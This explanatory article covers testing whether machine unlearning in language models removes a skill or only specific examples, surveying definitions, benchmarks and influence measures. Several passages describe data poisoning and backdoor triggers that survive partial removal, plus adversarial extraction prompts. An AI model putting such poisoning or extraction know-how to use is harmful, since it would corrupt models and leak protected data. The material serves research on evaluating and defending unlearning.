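# Capability-level holdout tasks: testing whether unlearning removed a skill or only specific examples

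## What is a capability-level holdout task?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Interest in it began with privacy law, in particular the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and has grown with copyright suits over the text used to train large language models. The simplest way to meet a deletion request is to train a new model without the data. Doing this for every request costs too much with a large language model, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that adjust the existing model.

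A capability-level holdout task tests whether a model still has a skill it learned from examples that unlearning was meant to remove. Most checks of unlearning ask the model about the deleted examples themselves and count it a success when the model no longer answers correctly. A model can pass such a check and still have the skill, much as a student can forget every exercise in a textbook and still know algebra.

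### Three models and two definitions

The training data D consists of the forget set F, whose influence has to be removed, and the retain set R, which is everything else. The original model is trained on all of D. Applying an unlearning method to the original model produces the unlearned model. The retrained reference is trained on R alone with the same procedure as the original, and it represents what the model would have been if F had never been used.

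Training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the examples usually vary from run to run, so two runs on the same data give two somewhat different models. For this reason Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, define unlearning through probability distributions over models. Write Train(S) for the random model that results from training on a dataset S, Unlearn(M, F) for the result of applying an unlearning method to a model M and a forget set F, and L[ ] for the probability distribution of whatever stands in the brackets. Unlearning is exact when, for every D and every F within it,

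L[Unlearn(Train(D), F)] = L[Train(R)].

The left side describes the models one might get by training on everything and then unlearning F. The right side describes the models one might get by never training on F. Under exact unlearning, each possible model has the same probability under both procedures. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), points out that this is a far stronger condition than giving the same answers to a list of prompts.

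Hardly any method for large models can meet it, so most work settles for approximate unlearning:

Dist(L[Unlearn(Train(D), F)], L[Train(R)]) ≤ τ.

Dist is a measure of the distance between two distributions, and τ (tau) is the largest distance allowed. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a result. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires that the probability of any set of outcomes under either retraining or unlearning be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, an outcome that occurs in 20% of retrained models must occur in roughly 18 to 22% of unlearned ones. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning again.

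The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance. One can compare the models' weights or their behaviour. Comparing behaviour requires a set of prompts and a rule for generating answers, and the measured distance depends heavily on the prompts. If they all come from F, the distance will be small for any two models that differ only on prompts outside F.

Both definitions concern data. Some researchers instead start from an unwanted behaviour and use example sets only to illustrate it, as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does. Their aim can differ from deleting particular examples.

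### The case of the reasoning traces

Several companies that sell access to AI models forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Suppose, as Yoon and colleagues do, that a developer does so anyway. It collects a leading model's reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and trains its own model on them. The developer's model gets measurably better at mathematics. Someone later demands that the developer make its model unlearn the traces. F is then a definite list of questions and solutions, so the formal definition applies directly.

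There is evidence that traces can carry a skill. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared small "student" models trained on a teacher's full traces with students trained only on the final answers. On GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems, the three students trained on traces scored 30.1%, 57.7% and 74.9%, while those trained on answers alone scored 4.2%, 5.2% and 6.1%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the difference was small for the weakest student (8.2% against 6.5%) and large for the strongest (44.2% against 10.4%). Part of the gap may exist because answer-only training could teach a student to skip its working, so these figures do not measure how much the traces added to what the students could do before. They do strongly suggest that the students trained on traces learned more than a list of final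 answers.

A developer could respond to the demand with minimal effort by putting a filter in front of its model that compares each incoming question with the questions in F. The filter returns "I don't know" if it finds a match and otherwise passes the question to the model. Accuracy on the forget set falls to zero, so a test made of forget-set questions would show complete success. But the weights haven't changed, so the system answers every mathematics problem outside F exactly as before, using whatever skill the traces taught it.

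Training the model itself to refuse is a less crude version of the same thing. The training objective raises the probability of a stock refusal on the forget-set prompts, but it does not target how the model works through other problems. Refusal may well spread to related questions, but the objective does not control how far.

The score of zero is also odd because a model trained on R alone would probably solve some of the questions in F, since R may contain plenty of other mathematics. A model that declines every question in F therefore scores below the retrained reference on the forget set, while its performance on everything else is unchanged and perhaps well above the reference. By the definition, it has failed both on the forget set and on everything else.

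### The definitions of Yoon, Jun and No

Yoon and colleagues call what the filter leaves untouched a derived capability. This is a competence that is "plausibly attributable to training on F", alone or in combination with the rest of the data, and that extends beyond the exact examples in F. Their main case is mathematical reasoning learned from traces, but the term also covers habits of style and software tool use, and factual knowledge that comes back when someone rephrases the question. Data poisoning is perhaps the clearest example. An attacker plants a few training examples so that the model will misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears, and what matters is whether the trigger still works, not whether the model can recite those examples.

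A capability-level holdout task tests a capability that F plausibly induced, without reusing any prompts from F. For the reasoning traces, the proposed tasks are mathematics problems from outside the distribution of the original training questions. Under this proposal, benchmarks would include such tasks alongside the usual forget-set questions, relearning tests and other attempts to recover the lost ability. Scores would be meaningful only in comparison with the retrained reference, so the unlearned model may keep a skill that the reference also has.

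The word "plausibly" lets an evaluator choose a skill to test before anyone has shown that F taught it. This makes a holdout task easier to design, but it makes drawing conclusions from the results risky. The paper makes an argument about terminology and evaluation and reports no experiment, so it gives no worked example of a holdout task and no evidence of how often forget-set tests and holdout tasks give different results.

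### How the task differs from its neighbours

Suppose F contains a trace for the question "What is the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5?" Its steps are that 7 leaves remainder 2, that the remainders of successive powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1, and that 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1. The transferable skill is looking for a repeating cycle in the remainders. Four invented questions show how the tests differ.

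| Type of test | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-set question | Find the remainder when you divide 7¹⁰⁰ by 5. | 1 |
| Reworded question | If you split 7¹⁰⁰ into groups of five, how much is left over? | 1 |
| Retain-set or utility question | A train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed? | 72 km/h |
| Capability-level holdout question | Today is Wednesday. Which day of the week will it be in 10⁵⁰ days? | Friday |

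The reworded question is a better test than the original because it would get past the filter described above. But it still has the same answer, so a model that had only memorised "7¹⁰⁰, 5, remainder 1" could get it right without knowing why. A model could not get "Friday" from memory of the trace. It would have to see that weekdays repeat every seven days, work out that the powers of 10 leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 on division by 7 before repeating, and find that the fiftieth power leaves 2. A real task would need many such questions, because a random guess at a weekday is right one time in seven.

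The train question has a different purpose. Retain-set and utility tests check for collateral damage, so the evaluator picks abilities that unlearning should leave intact and hopes the score stays up. On a holdout task, a score that stays up may mean that the skill survived unlearning. Yoon and colleagues stress that their holdout tasks are not utility tests, a necessary warning because you can't tell from a question's wording which kind of test it belongs to.

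GSM8K can be used to test either whether unlearning removed a skill or whether it preserved one. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), the forget set consists of 150 MATH problems in counting and probability, geometry and number theory, while GSM8K and 200 problems from other MATH categories are used to check what the model has kept. One strong update of all the model's weights cut the forget-set score sharply and lowered the GSM8K score by more than six points. The paper counts the GSM8K drop as damage. If the forget set had instead contained traces that improved the model's handling of word problems, a drop on GSM8K might have been what deletion required. Deciding between these two readings requires knowing how a model trained without the forget set would score on GSM8K.

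Membership tests are further away, since they do not ask the model to solve anything. They try to establish whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from the fact that a model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. An evaluator computes a statistic of this kind for the texts in F and for similar texts that the model has never seen, then checks how well the statistic separates the two groups. A membership test could come out clean while the skill survives, because the trace of individual sentences and the ability to find cycles need not disappear together. (Researchers also call the never-seen texts in such a test a "holdout set". They serve as a comparison group there, and have nothing to do with capabilities.)

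### What the existing benchmarks measure

*K-Bench* (2026) names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as three benchmarks that dominate the evaluation of unlearning in language models. Yoon and colleagues discuss a fourth, RWKU. Two of the four have a retrained reference.

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned language models (gave already trained models further training) on all 200, then set the task of making the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictitious, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. The retrained reference therefore takes little compute to make, since it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining authors.

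TOFU's main measurement is a truth ratio, calculated for each question. For a question such as which genre the invented writer Carmen Montenegro mostly works in, the evaluator takes the average probability the model gives to several false answers (such as romance) and divides it by the probability it gives to a reworded true answer (historical fiction), adjusting for length. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with those of the retrained reference. The p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means the test found no clear difference. On the smallest forget set, none of the four baseline methods reached 0.05.

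So TOFU has the right kind of reference, but on F it tests recall of facts about the deleted authors, and it reuses the training questions. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that combines TOFU and MUSE and can also run WMDP, therefore added reworded questions and membership tests. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses this reference, computing forget quality against models fine-tuned only on the retain set. According to Yoon and colleagues, however, several papers have used TOFU's data without the reference and judged success by whether the model fails to reproduce the answers. R-TOFU, an offshoot that *SoK* (2025) lists in its review of benchmarks, focuses on reasoning.

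*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, taken from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores unlearned models on six criteria: verbatim memory of the text, knowledge of its contents, privacy leakage, preserved utility, performance with larger forget sets, and performance under repeated unlearning requests. It, too, fine-tunes a reference model on the retain set alone, and uses that model to calculate the privacy score. The evaluator measures how well a membership test separates forget-set texts from never-seen ones in the unlearned model, subtracts the same figure for the reference model, and divides the difference by the reference model's figure.

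The comparison is looser for memory and knowledge. These scores measure word overlap with the true text or answer, from 0 to 100, and lower is considered better. On questions about the deleted news articles, the original model scored 63.9 and the retrained reference scored 33.1, although the reference had never trained on those articles. Its score presumably came from lucky guesses, stock phrasing and whatever the retained articles had in common with the deleted ones. Plain gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the correct text, scored 0 both on these questions and on questions about the articles it should have kept. Its score on the deleted articles is about as far below the reference (33.1 points) as the original model's is above it (30.8 points), even though 0 would look like the best possible result on its own.

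RWKU has no forget set. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people as targets for *RWKU* and gave the unlearning method only the person's name and the model, reasoning that nobody could find every passage about Stephen King in a pretraining corpus. Their 13,131 probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, membership tests, and adversarial prompts that use role play and similar tricks to extract the information. Another 11,379 probes check knowledge of related people and things. Because F is unspecified, RWKU has no reference model retrained without it. The benchmark measures how thoroughly a method has suppressed knowledge about a person, under more adversarial pressure than TOFU or MUSE apply.

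WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is in one respect the closest of the four to a capability test. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge useful for building weapons. The aim is to lower accuracy on these questions while maintaining scores on general tests. The paper reports 4,157 questions, but *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes the current version as having 3,668. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) chose WMDP to study the removal of capabilities rather than single memorised items.

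WMDP supplies texts to unlearn from, and its questions are not copies of them, but the link between the two is weak. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that Zephyr-7B, the model it uses for WMDP, was never fine-tuned on those texts, so the knowledge comes from its general training. *SHRED* (2026) searched the supplied texts for long words from the correct answers. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A low score on WMDP therefore indicates that a model does badly on dangerous topics, but not that it does as badly as a model trained without the supplied texts. The benchmark includes no such model for comparison, and that model might do rather well.

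None of the four contains a capability-level holdout task in the full sense. TOFU and MUSE have the reference but test forgetting on the contents of F. WMDP includes questions that go beyond its forget texts but lacks the reference.

### Is it enough that the model does not answer?

Yoon and colleagues argue that withholding an answer is not unlearning, and that it is not enough when the request is to remove the influence of the data. They agree that it is often enough when disclosure is the only concern, so they accept most of the objection that requiring more asks too much. According to that objection, the danger in most deployments is that a user obtains a private address, a chapter of a novel or instructions for a weapon. If the system reliably withholds these things, the harm does not occur, whatever remains in the weights.

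I̶n the reasoning-trace case the distinction is easy to see.

The company whose traces were copied objects because they made a competitor's model better at mathematics, not because users might read them. The model is still better at mathematics if it refuses to answer the original questions.

Even when the concern is disclosure, it isn't enough for a model to stop answering a fixed list of prompts. Jin and colleagues found that models that had stopped answering direct questions about a person revealed more when asked to fill in a blank or given an adversarial prompt. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that information about the forget set can remain recoverable from a model's internal representations even after its outputs suggest that it has forgotten. Li and colleagues, whose concern is misuse, favour unlearning over refusal training because a user who gets past a model's refusals gains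 little if the model lacks the knowledge.

Someone who wants a home address kept out of a chatbot's replies can reasonably accept a refusal that holds up against attempts to extract the address. A capability-level holdout task would not protect that person further.

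## When should deleting examples also delete a skill?

When the developer's model unlearns the copied reasoning traces, how much worse it should become at mathematics depends on what else it trained on. If the retain set is full of similar solutions, perhaps it should not get worse at all.

### Deleting examples or deleting a behaviour

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different problems. Both start from a list of examples, S, which is the same as the forget set F. "Untraining" S means matching a model trained on R, as the formal definition requires. They reserve "unlearning" for a more ambitious goal, in which S is only a sample of some behaviour. The target is then a model trained without S-full, the set of all training examples that show the behaviour.

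Deleting the examples in S and deleting the skill they teach amount to the same goal when S contains every training example of that skill. Otherwise the two goals can differ widely. A user who wants her photographs deleted is asking for untraining, which leaves in place what the model learned from other people's photographs. A company that has found thirty examples of sabotaged code in its training data, and suspects there are hundreds more, wants to remove the sabotage behavior itself, including anything the model learned from examples the company hasn't found.

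Most papers use "unlearning" for both. This report does too, but where the difference matters, it specifies whether the reference is the model trained without F or the model trained without S-full.

### Self-influence and cross-influence

An example's self-influence, or memorization score, measures how much its presence in the training data helps the model get that same example right. Triantafillou and colleagues take the definition from earlier work by Feldman. Let xᵢ be the question in example i and yᵢ the answer recorded with it. Let M be a model trained on all of D, and M₋ᵢ a model trained on D without example i. Then

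mem(i) = Pr[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[M₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the probabilities reflect the element of chance in training. Suppose a picture of a cat carries the label "chair". If 97 of 100 models trained with the picture call it a chair, and only 1 of 100 trained without it does, the score is 0.96. A typical cat labelled "cat" would score close to zero, since the other cats in the data teach the model the same thing.

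Cross-influence is the effect of example i on a different example j:

xinf(i, j) = Pr[M(xⱼ) = yⱼ] − Pr[M₋ᵢ(xⱼ) = yⱼ].

In the original definition, j also comes from the training data, but the formula works just as well when j is a fresh question. If we also remove all of F instead of one example, the formula describes what a capability-level holdout task is meant to detect. Removing the whole set at once is important. If F contains twenty copies of one trace, each copy has a score near zero because the model can still learn from the other nineteen, but deleting all twenty could leave the model unable to answer the question.

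### What can happen when F goes

Suppose F consists of ten traces like the one that finds the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ when divided by 5 by spotting a repeating cycle, and the fresh question is the one about the weekday in 10⁵⁰ days. Triantafillou and colleagues list three possible outcomes of removing F, and small changes to the data can produce each of them.

Suppose first that R contains five hundred other solutions that use cycles. A model trained on R would very likely solve both the forget-set questions and the weekday question. F has low self-influence and low cross-influence, so removing it changes almost nothing, and the right course is to leave the original model unchanged.

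Now suppose the ten traces end in misprinted answers, and the model has learned from them that the remainder is 3. Nothing else in the data supports 3, so the retrained reference would not give that answer, but it would still find the right weekday. Self-influence is high, cross-influence is low, and the model loses only what was in F.

Deleting the examples also deletes the skill when nothing in R teaches cycles. The retrained reference then fails on both the forget-set questions and the weekday question, because both kinds of influence are high. The loss will usually be partial, since influence is a difference between probabilities and R will often teach a little of the skill.

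The list omits a fourth combination, low self-influence with high cross-influence, which could well occur with reasoning traces. The traces might solve easy problems that a model trained on R gets right anyway, but demonstrate a method that helps with harder ones. The original model and the reference would then have the same accuracy on the questions in F, and measuring what the traces added would require new, harder questions.

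The choice of reference model matters most when R teaches the same skill as F. If R contains five hundred similar solutions, S-full for "finding cycles" is all 510 traces, and a model trained without them would probably get the weekday question wrong. An unlearned model that answers "Friday" therefore matches the model trained without F but not the one trained without S-full.

Differential privacy creates the same split by design. A model trained with it needs almost no further change to delete a single example, but would have to change a great deal to delete the concept behind that example. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows, because the standard bound for k examples replaces ε with kε. With ε = 0.1 and a thousand traces, the bound allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which provides no meaningful protection.

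### Facts that both sets contain

Overlap between F and R is easier to study with facts than with skills, because an experimenter can choose which document contains which fact. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also includes twelve who appear in no other. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on all five documents and then tried to make it unlearn the first. They compared the result with a reference model, the same base model fine-tuned on only the other four.

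The table below shows scores for three of the nine unlearning methods, measured by word overlap with the true answers, out of 100. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations on forget-set text. TAU uses gradient ascent and also subtracts the weight changes that further training on F would cause.

| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other documents |
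|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

As the account of influence predicts, the retrained reference had almost none of the facts unique to the deleted document and almost all of those repeated elsewhere. All nine methods kept too many of the unique facts and scored 25% to 66% lower than the reference on the shared ones.

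Some of that damage comes from the design of the experiment. Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score on facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70, so every method had to do some harm before it stopped. But the stopping rule does not explain why, for eight of the nine methods, the score fell by a larger proportion on the shared facts than on the facts found only in the retained documents. Being in F seems to have put a fact at risk even when four other documents supported it.

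*BLUR* (2025) tests how unlearned models handle overlap between the forget and retain sets by combining a question about each in a single prompt. It finds that even simple combinations make the models fail.

### When the list is incomplete

The opposite problem arises when R contains more of what someone wants removed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in image classifiers, using data they had tampered with. In one experiment, they added a small pattern of white pixels to the corner of 500 training images, 1% of the total, and gave them all the same label. A model trained on this data assigns that label to any image with the pattern, which makes the pattern a backdoor. In another experiment, they swapped the labels of half the cat images and half the dog images.

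They then supposed that a developer had identified between 10% and 100% of the tampered images, in steps of 10 percentage points. For each share, they deleted the identified images, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and measured its accuracy on unseen images of the affected kind. They repeated this with three random seeds.

With the swapped labels, accuracy rose steadily as the identified share grew, but with the backdoor, retraining brought no improvement while that share was below 80%. At 70%, the 150 tampered images left among nearly 50,000 were enough to teach the new model the backdoor. Retraining worked once every tampered image was identified.

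*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to statistical regularity, meaning how much the bad examples have in common. The white pattern always leads to the same label, so a model can learn the rule from a few images and apply it to every other picture with the pattern. Random labelling errors have nothing in common, so the ones left in R spoil the model's answers on those images and few others. Swapped cats and dogs fall in between. In the terms used above, examples that follow a shared rule have high cross-influence, and a few left undeleted can have nearly as much as the full set.

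Retraining's average performance depends on the mix of cases tested. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) tested only backdoors, with the number of identified images ranging from one to all of them. Retraining removed 40.68% of the backdoor's effect, while the paper's own method, which shrinks the weights that matter unusually much to the identified images, removed 93.72%. The later *REM* experiments also included swapped and random labels. On an image classifier with extra capacity for the method to use, the retrained model labelled 53.6% of the tampered images correctly, compared with 81.2% for the *REM* method, which steers the corruption into added neurons and then discards them. These averages include cases where the developer has found every tampered example and retraining does well, so they overstate how well it works for anyone who has found only a few.

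A similar result exists for a language, which is closer to a skill than images with white pixels are. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on simple stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the ability to remove. They left a varying share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so that a filter would miss them, and trained one set of models on what passed the filter. Even a small unlabelled share sharply improved the filtered model's predictions of Spanish text. The corpus had 1.2 billion tokens (pieces of words), so even a small share of the Spanish stories could contain a large amount of text.

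Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer the gold standard when the list is incomplete, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the point. This is true for their goal of removing the backdoor. But a model retrained without the identified images is still the right reference for removing the influence of those images. It keeps the backdoor because it learned it from other images, just as a model can keep the cycle method from other solutions.

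### Is the retrained model the right target?

Retraining can produce a model that nobody wants to use. A retrained model with a working backdoor is an extreme case, and Yoon and colleagues consider milder ones. If F contained the only reliable article about a court case, the retrained model may invent the verdict. If R contains the same information as F, the model may keep giving the answers that someone asked to have deleted, and the deletion will appear to that person to have failed.

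Yoon and colleagues reply that removing the influence of F does not guarantee that the model will give true answers, or stay silent, about things it could have learned from other sources. An operator who wants the model to say "I don't know" about the court case has a second goal and should test for it separately. They also accept that if F made the model better at something useful, the model has to lose that improvement. A method that preserves the improvement may be worth having, but it does not unlearn F.

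This works as a defence of the definition, but it leaves open which reference model a particular demand calls for. For the copied traces, the model trained without F seems right, since the rival can object to the use of its own traces but hardly to what the developer's model learned from textbooks. That argument requires F to contain all the copied traces. If the developer overlooked some, or kept reworded versions in R, the reference model has also learned from the rival's work, and matching it proves much less than it seems to. Nobody knows how few traces would be enough to preserve a method of reasoning. A white pattern is surely easier to learn, so the figure of 150 images does not carry over. An evaluator should still search R for leftover traces before concluding that the reference model learned the skill independently.

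For a backdoor, the model trained without S-full is the better target, and an evaluator can often test unlearning without having that model. A clean model ignores the white pattern, so the evaluator already knows how a successfully unlearned model should behave. But no one can predict how well a model that had never seen any mathematical reasoning would do on a mathematics test.

### Skills with no clear boundary

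For some abilities, S-full may not exist in any useful sense. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to behaviours for which removing a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful reference. They give edge detection as an exception. A vision model can learn to find edges from almost any picture, so there is no natural subset of pictures to leave out.

Much of mathematical reasoning is probably like this. A model could learn the idea of a repeating cycle from calendars, clock times, musical rhythm or computer code, none of which look like a trace about powers of 7. *DUSK* could separate shared facts from unique ones because every fact was placed deliberately, but no one places skills in a training corpus that way.

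It is also unclear which skill the ten traces represent. They are equally examples of finding cycles, number theory, step-by-step reasoning, and the rival model's writing style. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a partial list does not determine a single behaviour. S-full has 510 members on the narrowest reading, but on the widest it could include so much of the training data that a model trained without it would barely function. An evaluator could then learn nothing from that model's scores about what the ten traces had contributed.

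Using the model trained without F as the reference avoids this problem, which is a strong practical reason to use it for holdout tasks. F and R are both lists of examples, so a model trained on R gets a definite score on the weekday question even if no one can say where the skill of finding cycles begins and ends. If the model learned about cycles from calendars, its score already reflects that. The evaluator still has to decide which skills F might have taught, because comparing models on a task that tests none of those skills would not show whether unlearning removed them.

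## How can one tell which skills the forget set taught?

Yoon and colleagues ask evaluators to test capabilities "plausibly induced by F", but they give no procedure for finding them. When F contains copied mathematics traces, for example, scores on a broad mathematics benchmark may barely change if the traces affected only one of the many skills that mathematics involves. Evaluators have to guess which skills F taught and then check the guesses against trained models.

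### From a list of guesses to a measured gap

The evaluator starts by reading F and guessing which skills it taught. The copied traces might suggest finding repeating cycles, adding fractions, and writing out the working before the answer. For each skill, the evaluator picks a task on which a model trained without F should do worse than one trained with it, and writes down that prediction before seeing any scores.

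The subject matter of F is an incomplete guide to the skills it taught. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture that included legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.4%, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, a drop few people would have predicted from a list of legal topics. *CapTrack* sorts 28 benchmarks into what a model can do when prompted ideally, what it does by default (for instance, how long its answers are), and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. Thede and colleagues designed it to track the side effects of fine-tuning, but it would also serve as a checklist of skills and habits that a reader of F might overlook.

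The evaluator also needs control tasks, which test skills that F should not have affected. The best controls differ from the candidate task only in the skill they test. If the candidate is a set of calendar problems that need a cycle, a good control is a set of word problems of similar length that don't need one. If the traces had only taught the model to write out its working, a model trained without them would do worse on both sets.

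The next step is to train several models on D and several on R and give them all the same tasks. The induced gap (a convenient shorthand, not an established term) is, for a task T,

gap(T) = mean score on T of models trained on D − mean score on T of models trained on R.

This is the cross-influence of the entire set F, averaged over the questions in T. The table below gives invented results for four tasks, in per cent correct.

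| Task | Prediction | Trained on D | Trained on R | Induced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar problems that need a cycle | Worse without F | 61 | 44 | 17 |
| Adding fractions | Worse without F | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Word problems without cycles | No change | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| Questions about a French text | No change | 58 | 50 | 8 |

Only the calendar problems can test whether unlearning removed something, because only on those do the original model and the reference score differently. If the developer left the original model unchanged and declared it unlearned, it would still score about 61 on the calendar problems, far above the reference's 44, so the test would detect the failure. On fractions it would score 92, the same as the reference, and would pass even though nothing had been removed.

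The evaluator can still use the fractions task as a control to detect damage, because an unlearned model that scores 75 on it has lost something that F never contributed. The task may also be too easy, since a score of 92 leaves little room for F to have helped, and harder fractions problems might reveal a gap.

The French questions fail as a control, perhaps because some of the traces were in French, or because the two groups of models differ in more than whether they trained on F. R is smaller than D, so if a developer keeps the number of passes over the data the same, the models trained on R get fewer updates. If the developer equalises the updates instead, those models see each remaining example more often. Neither difference matters much when F is a tiny part of D, but when F is large, either could shift scores on every task, and control tasks are the best way to notice this.

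A gap can also be negative. If the legal data caused the drop in multilingual robustness, a model trained without that data would score higher on those tests, and successful unlearning should raise the score. The study by Thede and colleagues can't show whether the legal data caused the drop, because it compared the model before and after training on the whole mixture and did not test training without the legal half.

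### Why selection needs its own questions and runs

Suppose an evaluator tries twenty candidate tasks and F affected none of them. Chance will still produce gaps, and if the errors in those gaps are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the largest gap will average about 5.6 points. If the evaluator picks that task and reuses the same scores in the final test, they will report an induced gap where none exists.

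Fresh questions remove only part of the problem. If one of the models trained on D is unusually good at calendar problems because of its starting weights, it will also do well on new ones, and the false gap will come back. Fresh training runs alone aren't enough either, because the chosen questions may happen to resemble a few traces in F much more closely than the task as a whole does. Every model trained on D would then do well on them.

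The evaluator should select tasks with one set of questions and models, and measure the final gaps with a different set of each. The model that the developer intends to unlearn should also be left out of the selection. If it were included, tasks it happened to do well on by chance would count as skills learned from F, and unlearning would appear to have failed if the model still did well on them afterward.

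This at least doubles the number of training runs, which makes it tempting to look for candidate skills by cheaper means.

### Leaving data out

Training models with and without some of the data is the most direct way to find out what that data taught. Similar experiments on other datasets can also suggest what to look for in the forget set.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* contains the comparison closest to the copied-traces case. Students trained on full traces far outscored students trained on final answers alone. The students were Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. They were trained on questions from a benchmark's training set and tested on separate questions, which for GSM8K came from a version called GSM8K-Platinum, so they could not have reached their scores by repeating traces they had seen.

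The test questions still resembled the training questions in style and presumably in method of solution. Yoon and colleagues ask for problems from outside the training distribution, which is a harder test. A student that does well on new GSM8K questions might still fail to apply the reasoning about cycles from a problem about powers of 7 to a problem about weekdays.

The difference between the two groups of students is also not an induced gap. An induced gap requires a comparison with students that never trained on the traces' questions in any form, but the answer-only students trained on those questions and their answers. The published comparison doesn't report the students' scores before training, so it can't show whether answer-only training lowered scores by teaching students to skip their working.

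A third group of students trained on traces that another model had rewritten in dense technical jargon. They scored 5.9%, 8.6% and 13.6% on GSM8K, each less than a fifth of the same model's score after training on the original traces. A judge model rated MATH traces rewritten this way almost as coherent as the originals (3.90 against 3.97 out of 5). The questions and final answers were the same, so the presentation of the reasoning must have caused most of the drop in scores. An evaluator who listed only the topics of the problems in F would have treated the two sets of traces as equivalent.

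Traces are also much longer than answers, so a student learns from many more tokens per question even if it sees every question equally often. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which studies how to construct traces for a particular student, separates the choice of traces from what it calls the recipe: the exposure of each example, the allocation of the training loss, and the number of updates. A comparison that changes both can't show which one caused a gap.

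*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) gives a better idea of what reasoning text adds. It trained agents to operate websites using a teacher's recorded actions, with or without the teacher's reasoning. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the agent trained with the full reasoning succeeded 41.5% of the time and the agent trained without it 33.6%. Both learned from the actions, so the 7.9-point difference is probably closer to the contribution of the reasoning.

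In the same experiment, the blocks of reasoning averaged 1,011 characters. Success fell to 31.0% when the experimenters cut them to 500 characters and to 26.8% at 250, so truncated reasoning did worse than no reasoning. The paper's explanation is that students learn to break off mid-thought. A developer who removes F by cutting traces short could therefore produce a reference model that scores too low, which would make the induced gap too large.

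Some data teaches skills that one wouldn't guess from its topic. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that different kinds of sequence improved different kinds of algorithmic reasoning. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on similar abstract data before ordinary training on language, code or mathematics, and reported improvements in several domains. Both papers used the abstract data first, and it might have less effect when mixed with other training data. Still, if F contains symbol sequences that look meaningless, that is a reason to test reasoning and to avoid using reasoning tasks as controls.

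### Estimating the influence of single documents

Influence functions offer a way to estimate the effect of a document without retraining. They calculate how a model's answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training. Write θ for the model's weights, L(x, θ) for the training loss on document x, and f(θ) for the log-probability of the model's answer. The influence of x on the answer is

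I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

The last term, ∇L(x, θ), is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss on the document fastest, so training on the document pushes the weights the opposite way. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) converts the shift in the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

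In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic (such as (7 − 4) × 7), the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

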